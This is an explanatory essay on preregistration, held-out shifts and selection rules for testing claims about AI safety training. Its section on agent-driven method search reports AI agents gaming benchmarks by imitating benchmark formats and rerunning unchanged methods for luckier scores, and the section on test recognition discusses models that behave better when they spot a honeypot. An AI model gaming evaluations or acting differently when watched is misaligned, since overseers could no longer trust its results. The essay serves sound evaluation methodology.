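Every training method leaves choices open, such as the learning rate, the mix of data and the checkpoint to keep. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) studied these choices in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* for classifiers trained on several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and used on a domain they have never seen. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting the model, because the method's performance depends on that rule.

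They compare three rules, and each has an equivalent in safety training.

| Selection rule | Equivalent for a model trained on chats and some tools |
|---|---|
| Validation data from the training domains | Keep the version that does best on new examples of the same chats and tools |
| Leave one training domain out at a time | Train without each tool in turn, and keep the settings that do best on the missing tools |
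| Validation data from the test domain | Keep the version that does best on the held-out tool |

The third rule uses data from the domain the model is not supposed to have seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label such results clearly and to limit access to the test domain. In their experiments, they allowed one evaluation per setting and did not use the test domain to decide when to stop training.

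When every method had the same datasets, tuning effort and selection rules, ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well as the specialized methods. Some of the specialized methods' published advantages had apparently come from unequal tuning or selection, which Hofman and colleagues warn about.

The second rule suits a claim about new tools best, because it favors settings that carry over to tools absent from training. But it multiplies the number of training runs, and it only helps if the development tools differ from each other in similar ways to the confirmatory tools. Whichever rule a team uses, the plan should state it as an instruction that leaves no judgment for later, such as *keep the final checkpoint of the settings with the lowest average failure rate on the four development tools*.

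### Separate shifts, a budget of looks and fresh batches

A team can do all its tuning on one set of shifts and keep another set for the confirmatory test. For example, it might tune on web retrieval, calendars and file search, and not run the model with payments or messaging until the recipe is final. If the team draws both sets at random from one list of tools, the development results will give it a fair idea of how the confirmatory test will go. Using several development shifts also makes narrow tuning harder. When the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, the top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not tuned on.

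The plan should state how many times anyone may look at the confirmatory shifts. Anyone who can change the training has looked if they receive any information about the result, including a score, a transcript, the word "failed", or a colleague's remark that payments seem to be the problem. The simplest way to enforce the limit is to have someone who can't change the training hold the scenarios and log each request.

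Testing only once is cleanest, but a team that fails its only test will still want to improve the model. It can prepare several batches of confirmatory shifts in advance and open a new one for each attempt. Once opened, a batch becomes development data, and the team can study the model's failures on it. If the training never works and the team can try three fresh batches at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is about 14%. Testing each at 1.67% keeps the total below 5%. The team should report the failed attempts along with any success.

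Dividing the available shifts into batches weakens the claim a team can make from each test, because each batch covers fewer shifts. Suppose a team has 60 tools drawn at random from a large registry. If it tests all of them once and all pass, it can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the registry would pass. If it divides them into four batches of 15 and every tool in one batch passes, it can conclude with the same confidence only that at least 82% would pass. A team that expects to need several attempts has to accept the weaker claim or find more tools.

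Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, studied when it helps to combine several numerical prediction models differently in different parts of the data, instead of using one fixed blend. Each test case paired a dataset with a shift, such as learning from bike rentals in 2011 and predicting those in 2012. They used five cases to design a statistic that predicts the benefit, then froze it and tested it on two successive batches of new cases, the first with five cases and the second with two.

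Before the first batch, they wrote down which cases they expected to benefit, and they were wrong about two of the five. The statistic predicted the correct direction in both. Its correlation with the actual benefit was 0.98 across the 12 cases, which included the five they had used to design the statistic. When they added four cases from a third batch, the correlation fell to 0.83.

Zhou and Lin also used the third batch to test a rule for deciding when to abandon the fixed blend. They had already tried the rule on the first 12 cases, so they treated those results as retrospective and froze the rule before downloading the new data. The rule lowered the average error by 0.184 in standardized units on the old cases, but by only 0.0035 on the new ones, about a fiftieth as much. The new datasets may have left less room for improvement, but anyone relying on the old cases would have greatly overestimated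 how much the rule would help on the new ones.

The rule still met all the criteria set beforehand, chiefly that it should never do much worse than the fixed blend. A fresh batch protects against tuning but can't make up for a weak criterion, and this one was easy to meet because the rule chose the fixed blend itself in 10 of the 12 runs. The rule improved on the blend by 11% and 16% in the other two runs, but both came from one dataset.

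### When agents search for the training method

Automated search makes this more pressing because agents can tune to a test much faster than people can. Chen and colleagues, working in a research program at Anthropic, studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and received its benchmark scores. The best result for each failure was selected from roughly 150 methods, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upward.

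They gave each test a different role.

| Test | Who used the scores | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks | The agents, after every method | Tuning |
| One further benchmark | The researchers, to choose among the leading methods | Selection |
| Petri audit | Nobody, until the choice was final | Confirmation |

Chen and colleagues state that they used the further benchmark as a validation set to choose a method, and Petri as the test. Petri is Anthropic's auditing tool, in which one language model improvises conversations meant to provoke bad behavior and another grades the result. The chosen method did better than the untrained model on almost every failure. For the further benchmark, they reported results from the method that ranked first on the agents' own benchmarks, so scores on the further benchmark had not influenced which method they reported there.

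The held-out test was protected mostly by technical measures. Its data belonged to a separate user account, and the agents' processes could not read it. The agents submitted a trained model and received only summary scores. Before each training run, the agent wrote a description of its method, which the system froze, and a monitor checked the code for benchmark data. But the benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web, so the system depended on the monitor to catch an agent that imitated the benchmarks. For power seeking and privacy, the shift was also small, because the held-out test was a different part of a benchmark the agents had tuned on.

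Monitoring after the runs found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In ten of these, agents built training data to copy a benchmark's format. In 26 others, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these reruns was the only cheating attempt to reach the top three for its failure. Human teams also rerun methods this way when they retrain with new seeds until they like the result, often without regarding it as cheating.

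For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The audit therefore detected almost no improvement between the middle of the ranking and the top. This could be because the later gains were mostly tuning to the benchmarks, or because these small models had no more room to improve. Four audited methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

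A side condition that would do for a single model is also too weak when a long search can try 150, because the search will find methods that barely pass. The agents' methods had to pass a capability check, which rejected a model only if its whole confidence interval lay below the untrained model's. A model therefore failed only if its score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. The models trained with the ten winning methods all followed instructions less well than the untrained models, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 points.

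In a second set of experiments, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents spent a week tuning directly on Petri scores. This made the audit a development test, so the final scores measure how well the search did on the target it was optimizing. The same applies to the paper's most striking result, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions against the same kind of audit and raised the Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. A claim about generalization for any of these models would require an evaluation that was not used in the search.

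### When a model learns to recognize tests

Repeated tuning can also teach a model to tell tests from real use. Honeypots often share features such as a fictional company, an imminent shutdown and a secret left in plain sight. A model trained on thousands of similar scenarios might learn to respect authorization, or it might learn to behave well in scenes like these and act as before everywhere else. Either would bring the rate of misbehavior on honeypots close to zero. In Anthropic's study, training on near-copies of the honeypots brought little improvement elsewhere, which is what one would expect if the model had learned to recognize the tests, but simple narrow learning would also explain it.

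Leaving honeypot scenarios out of training doesn't remove the risk. If some versions of a model are better at spotting tests, and behave better when they spot one, a developer who keeps the version that misbehaves least in honeypots will tend to keep one that is good at spotting tests.

In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues checked whether the models suspected a test. A judge rated each audit conversation from 1 (no sign that the model suspected a test) to 10 (the model volunteered that it was being tested and explained how it knew). They rejected any trained model that scored significantly higher than the untrained one. This check is easy to specify beforehand, but it would miss a model that recognized a test without saying so.

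For a stronger check, the team writes two versions of each scenario, with the same task and temptation, and compares the model's behavior in them. One version has the usual signs of a test, and the other has realistic names, files and clutter. Suppose the failure rates are as follows.

| Model | Obvious test | Realistic version | 
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | 20% | 20% |
| Safety-trained | 4% | 13% |

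Training reduced failures by 16 points in the obvious tests but by only 7 in the realistic ones, so 9 points of the apparent benefit depended on signs that the model was being tested. The comparator fails equally often in both versions, so a difference in difficulty does not explain the gap. The plan should make the realistic version the primary one and limit the difference between the two reductions, for example by requiring its whole confidence interval to lie below 5 points.

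The team also needs evidence that the realistic version is realistic. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced the realism win rate, which measures how hard it is to distinguish audit transcripts from real deployment interactions. A plan could require a minimum realism win rate before the team looks at any safety results. If the scenarios fall short, the team can rewrite them without having learned anything about how the model behaves.

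## Recording the plan, and whether recorded plans work

If a team publishes its plan and results on the same day, with a threshold of 5 points and an estimated reduction of 6, readers can't tell whether the team chose the threshold before the test or after seeing the estimate. A dated record from before the test would let them check. Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether such records make research more reliable.

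### Two protocols

Hofman and colleagues use two forms because researchers learn a lot about a problem while they train models on it. Researchers complete form A before any training, and form B after settling on a model but before testing it.

| Form | What researchers record | Equivalent for a claim about safety training |
|---|---|---|
| A, before training | Question, outcome, input variables, training and test data, changes to the data, metrics, baselines | The claim, the training distribution, shifts, metric, comparator and threshold |
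| B, before testing | Method, seeds, settings and computing budget; any earlier access to the test data; secondary analyses; changes since form A | The final model and how the team chose it; every look at the confirmatory shifts; secondary outcomes; changes since form A |

Before form A, researchers may look at how each variable is distributed, but not at how the variables relate to the outcome. Likewise, a safety team could read its scenarios and check that the tools work, but not run a model on the scenarios and look at the failure rate. Between the forms, researchers may change the plan, as long as they list the changes before the test.

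Hofman and colleagues tried the forms with six doctoral students in machine learning. In a 90-minute session, each student built a model to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 predictors. Several needed reminders to commit to a choice. One considered registering two versions of the problem, which would have left it unclear which result counted. Another registered one way of filling in missing values and came to prefer a different one during training, but kept to the plan.

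The interviewers then asked what the students would do if the test accuracy was lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described changing the model or its inputs and testing again on the same data, which would bias the estimate if they didn't report having done so. Two of those three had also named benefits of preregistration.

Six answers to a hypothetical question can't show how common this is, and the trial had no comparison group of students working without the forms. But it shows that people can fill in a plan without understanding why they may use the test data only once. A safety team should therefore restrict access to the scenarios rather than rely on the form alone.

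PREP-Eval, the 2026 protocol by Carro and colleagues, covers evaluations of any kind of AI system. A team sets its goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan and registers it before running the tests. The team may return to an earlier stage at any time, but it has to document and justify each departure from the registered plan. Carro and colleagues wrote the protocol particularly for small and medium-sized teams without an established procedure, and suggest that it could also set the terms of an evaluation contract. They complain that developers' reports on new models contain little about why the developer chose its benchmarks, or whether it ran others and left them out. The three laboratory studies discussed earlier lack the same information.

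Applying PREP-Eval to six use cases shows that the protocol is usable, but not that it makes results more accurate. For a claim about safety training, a single registration before the tests is not quite enough, because the final model doesn't exist when the team writes its plan. The team therefore uses Form B to identify the final model before anyone tests it.

### What a dated record can show

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing even one comma in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A team can therefore publish the hash of its plan now and the plan itself later, and anyone can check that the two match.

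| Record | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| File on the team's own computer | Nothing | Contents and date |
| Commit (a saved version) in a private code repository | The order of changes, if the team later releases the full history | The dates, which the team can rewrite |
| Hash on a public site | That the released plan existed by that date | That the team didn't post hashes of other plans too |
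| Entry in a public registry | Contents and date | That the team registered only this plan |

Hofman and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers could commit their forms to the repository that holds their code. This is convenient, but a private repository gives outsiders no independent evidence of the date. Registries such as AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework (OSF) provide that evidence and let researchers keep the plan private at first.

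The records for *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) are unusually complete, but readers still have to take the author's word for when the plan was frozen. The study tested whether people can rely on the confidence levels of Laya, a small model that answers fixed-choice questions about business cases such as invoices and security alerts. Nandakishore released the plan, its hash and logs of the runs, and gives the time of the freeze as 15:50 UTC on September 26, 2026. The plan lists its authorization time as 15:46, and the log of the first run after the freeze begins at 15:51. These times are consistent, but they all come from the author's own files. If Nandakishore had posted the hash publicly at 15:50, readers wouldn't have to trust those files.

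Even a registry can't show that the results didn't exist when the plan was registered. A team could run its test in secret, write a plan to fit the results, and then register it. This is hard to do with a drug trial, which takes years and involves hundreds of people, but a test of a language model may take an afternoon.

### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, address this problem for researchers who use language models to label data. Such researchers can reword a prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want, and they can do this before registering a plan because a released model is always available. The proposed remedy is to finalize the procedure on current models, register it, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

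A stranger should be able to apply the rule for which models are eligible, as with the rule for shifts. Thomas and colleagues accepted general conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were listed on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They excluded small and special-purpose versions, and any model that gave unusable answers more than half the time. They registered their plan on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later.

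To measure how well this works, they chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model had to say which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by an AI, when presumably none were. In the second, it had to say which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, for 100 pairs in which the later day had fewer in about half. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on each model. They counted a combination as a successful manipulation if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to an AI, or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

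Across 20 models, manipulations that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the preregistered test, six of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

Most of the manipulations were weak, however. With 100 pairs of diary days, a result must reach 59% to be significant in a one-sided test, and only two of the 44 did. The full diary results, which include the combinations that never worked, cover 184 usable pairings of a model with a combination of prompt and settings. Of these, 44 (24%) reached the 53% bar. Combinations that had worked on one model reached that bar on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%).

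Tuning on the earlier model therefore gave almost no advantage on the next one, as the method requires. But the study is weak evidence about strong manipulations that exploit a flaw shared by many models.

Waiting for a new model without committing to a procedure gives much less protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one combination that met the threshold, and a researcher free to search could have found it. The method also didn't hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower more often, the next model detected the effect about as often as a second run of the same model did.

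A developer could test a safety training recipe this way by registering the recipe, the scenarios and the threshold before another company releases an open-weight model, then applying them to that model. The developer's own next model would be a weaker choice, because its staff may have had access to it for months before release. In the study, the median wait for an eligible model was about ten days, but it could be longer for models that outsiders can train.

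### Amendments and deviations

Plans have to allow for changes, because machines break and instructions turn out to be ambiguous. Readers need to know when each change happened and what the team had seen by then.

Li and Sreedhar put their 42 predictions about grammatical rules in one document, froze it under a version tag, and added later changes only as dated amendments. One amendment followed a failed attempt to restore a lost rule by adding examples of it to the training text. About a third of the examples had come after the model lost the rule, which might have explained the failure. They registered a test of this explanation after reading the first result but before any run with the new timing, so the test was confirmatory even though the idea came from the data. The rule still didn't return.

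Li and Sreedhar's list of passed, failed and unscoreable predictions shows how well they understood different parts of the problem. Overall, 22 of the 34 scoreable predictions came true. All three scoreable predictions about destroying the first rule came true, but only three of six about restoring it did, and both predictions based on their theory of which rules survive were wrong. A team could label failed predictions "unscoreable", so it has to register in advance the validity checks that put a prediction in that category, as Li and Sreedhar did.

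Plans can also contain conflicting clauses. Nandakishore wanted to reproduce Laya's published scores before freezing the plan. One clause allowed this because the reproduction involved no fitting, but a higher-priority clause kept the test data closed until every choice was final. Nandakishore ran the reproduction first, labeled it retrospective, and recorded the broken condition as a failure.

The early look showed that Laya was less confident than its accuracy warranted, and Nandakishore acknowledges that this influenced the framing of later questions. A colleague could have caught the conflict before the freeze by listing every point where the plan allowed anyone to open the test data.

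A very strict rule about deviations can cause its own problems. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, studied harnesses, meaning the prompts, token limits and retry rules around a language model. They registered the last of their four studies on OSF. In the plan, they promised to commit a list of hashes, one for the exact text of each request to the models, before the final stages of testing. Their software saved every text and hash as it ran, but nobody committed the list beforehand.

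They disclosed this before those stages but didn't call it a deviation. After the results were known, the AI coding agent Codex found in a review that the lapse was a deviation, and that under their own rule any deviation made every claim in the study merely descriptive. They accepted this, so five claims that had met their criteria lost that status, although all 8,426 numbers in the analysis stayed the same.

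It would be better to match the penalty for a deviation to what the deviation could have affected. A late log should carry little penalty if other records show what happened. A claim should lose its confirmatory status if researchers dropped a tool after seeing its failure rate. A plan can also permit changes in advance to deal with likely problems. Xu and Chen's plan allowed one change of graphics card before the final stages, so they could switch without deviating when they needed a new card.

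For each deviation, the team should report what the plan said, what it did instead, when and why it decided to change, and which results it had seen by then. Where possible, it should also give the result under both the original plan and the change.

### Whether registration worked in medicine

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of clinical trials, opened in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

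Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been able to choose the primary outcome after seeing the data, about half of the 25 could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. This suggests that registration contributed to the drop by fixing the primary outcome in advance.

But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed. Ordinary heart care improved over these decades, which left less room for a new drug to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out placebo use, because the share of trials with a placebo hadn't changed, and industry funding, because it was unrelated to the results. However, they had no group of large, unregistered trials from the same later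 years, which would have been the most useful comparison.

Registration also doesn't ensure that researchers follow the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against its registry entry or protocol. On average, the 67 trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary outcomes, and added 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. In 58 trials, the discrepancies needed correcting. The researchers sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

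Not all of these discrepancies would mislead a reader about whether a treatment works, since a missing secondary outcome may be unimportant. But readers of these journals would not have learned about them from the articles. Finding them required someone to check the articles against the registry.

### Whether it worked in psychology

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) similarly compared 27 studies with their preregistered plans. The journal *Psychological Science* had published all of them with a preregistration badge. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all of its deviations and nine disclosed none. Most deviations concerned the sample size, the rules for excluding data or the statistical analysis, which are also the parts of a plan that a safety team could most easily depart from.

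In *Preregistration in practice* (2024), van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a calculation of the sample size they needed. But they reported neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects, both of which one would expect if preregistration had prevented much selective analysis.

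For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of 152 standard papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. The journal's promise to publish whatever the result removes much of the incentive to find a positive one. The gap may also be partly because researchers choose this format for replications and for hypotheses they doubt.

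These comparisons have a different weakness from the one in medicine, because the researchers chose whether to preregister. Hofman and colleagues point out that the researchers most likely to preregister may already be the most careful, in which case preregistration would change little. Measuring its effect properly would require a funder or journal to assign it at random.

The evidence is therefore stronger for plans that an outsider reviews and enforces than for plans that a team only files. A developer that wants others to believe a safety claim should pay an outsider to compare the report with the plan line by line. This might take a day for a plan of one or two pages.

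### Failures nobody foresaw

A plan covers only the failures its writers thought of, and the most important failures of an AI system may be ones nobody imagined. This is a good reason to keep exploring, which is compatible with having a plan. One student in the trial by Hofman and colleagues worried that the forms would have blocked an earlier discovery about language models, then realized that the work had been exploratory and wouldn't have needed them.

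Nandakishore's most useful warning came from an unplanned test. Of the 22 planned tests carried out, 20 succeeded, but all of them used cases from the same synthetic benchmark Laya had been trained for. Two more would have used 120 independently collected cases, but Nandakishore dropped them because nobody was available to label the data. As a substitute, Nandakishore asked Laya whether invented documents supported each of 120 claims. Laya was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% on the benchmark's yes-or-no questions.

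The drop is only a rough signal, because the two tasks differ and Nandakishore wrote the documents and claims for the new one. The label "exploratory" is correct, but a company considering Laya for new kinds of documents should still take the drop seriously.

Exploration is enough to show that a failure is possible. If the logs confirm that a model made a forbidden payment, then it can make one, whether or not anyone predicted it. The team needs a plan to claim a failure rate, an improvement or the absence of failures. To find out how common a newly discovered failure is, the team can write a new plan and test new scenarios.

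### A precise plan for the wrong test

A team can follow its plan and still learn little if it planned the wrong comparison. This nearly happened in the second study by Xu and Chen, which tested Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions about aging. The confirmatory comparison was between harnesses found by automated search and the plain model with its reasoning mode switched off. The plain model scored 20.3%, while two of the harnesses scored 54.0% and 54.5%, which looks like a large success.

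But a rule that always gives the same answer scored 53.9%. On questions about mortality, the model answered "yes" about 95% of the time in one harness and 98% in the other. Xu and Chen reported this comparison as descriptive and registered it as a hypothesis in their next study.

Planning doesn't reveal faults in the test software either. In the work that led to these studies, the software had been sending the model the correct answer along with each question. Repeating the experiment on new questions couldn't reveal this, because every repetition had the same fault. Xu and Chen later introduced six faults on purpose, one at a time. In 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, repeating the experiment with the same software reproduced the distorted result. They had found the original fault by other means, including a check that the number of tokens sent to the model matched the intended request.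 A team can run checks like this before it sees any safety results.

The plan should also state the assumption that links the test to real use, and defend it. A plan for testing payments might include this entry:

> The test assumes that the agent treats spending limits in our scenarios as it would treat limits set by customers. We copied the wording of the limits from 200 real instructions. The assumption fails if customers usually set limits in earlier conversations, which our scenarios leave out.

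A critic can then challenge the assumption before the results are known. Afterwards, the developer could dismiss the same criticism as motivated by dislike of the result, and a developer with a bad result could invent the criticism to explain that result away.

### Keeping the test secret

Publishing a detailed plan can spoil the test. Other developers could train on the scenarios, and the text could end up in the next model's pretraining data. One student in the trial by Hofman and colleagues also worried that rivals would copy ideas.

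The team can avoid this by publishing only a hash of the plan and the scenarios, and releasing the files after the test. If the plan is short and follows a standard form, someone could guess its contents, compute the hash of each guess, and see which one matches. To prevent this, the team can add a long random string to the file before hashing it, and release the string with the plan.

But secrecy makes it easier to cheat in another way, by posting hashes of ten plans with different thresholds and revealing only the one that the results satisfy. Thomas and colleagues discuss the same problem for private registrations, and note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries and that OSF makes every registration public after a set period. A developer that publishes its own hashes could number them and commit to revealing every plan by a stated date.

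A hash also doesn't keep the scenarios secret from the developer's own staff, so the team still needs its limits on who can see them. Once the scenarios are public, they can serve only as development tests.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Some researchers would replace the single planned analysis with a multiverse analysis, in which they list the defensible options for each choice, run every combination, and report all the results. For a safety test, two graders, two ways of averaging and three ways of treating crashed runs would give 12 analyses. If the reduction reaches the threshold in all 12, the conclusion doesn't depend on which of these options the team picks. A single planned analysis can't show this, and the options the team registered may be no better than the others.

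Thomas and colleagues object that researchers also choose which analyses to include in the set. Suppose the reduction reaches the threshold in eight of the 12 analyses and misses it in the four that count crashed runs as unsafe. If the team then decides that counting crashes as unsafe was never reasonable, it can report success in all eight remaining analyses. A multiverse chosen after seeing the results is open to the same bias as a single analysis chosen that way, but it looks more thorough.

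All 12 analyses also use the same trained models, so their agreement adds no evidence that the recipe would work in another training run.

The two approaches work well together. A plan can name one primary analysis, which decides the claim, and list the alternatives the team will also report. Nandakishore compared six ways of handling Laya's confidence levels, including leaving them alone, and had decided beforehand to choose the one with the lowest error score on the development data. That was the most flexible method. On new data, its error score was 0.77, no better than the unadjusted model's 0.70, while the four simpler adjustments all scored about 0.54.

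Under the plan, the hypothesis that the chosen method would help therefore failed. Because the study reports both this result and the six scores, readers can see that simple adjustments to the confidence levels work but that this rule for choosing between methods does not. The rule also failed on a second model that Nandakishore had trained. Someone who saw only the failed hypothesis might conclude that adjusting the confidence levels is useless. With only the scores and no fixed rule, the author could have presented one of the simpler methods as the natural choice.
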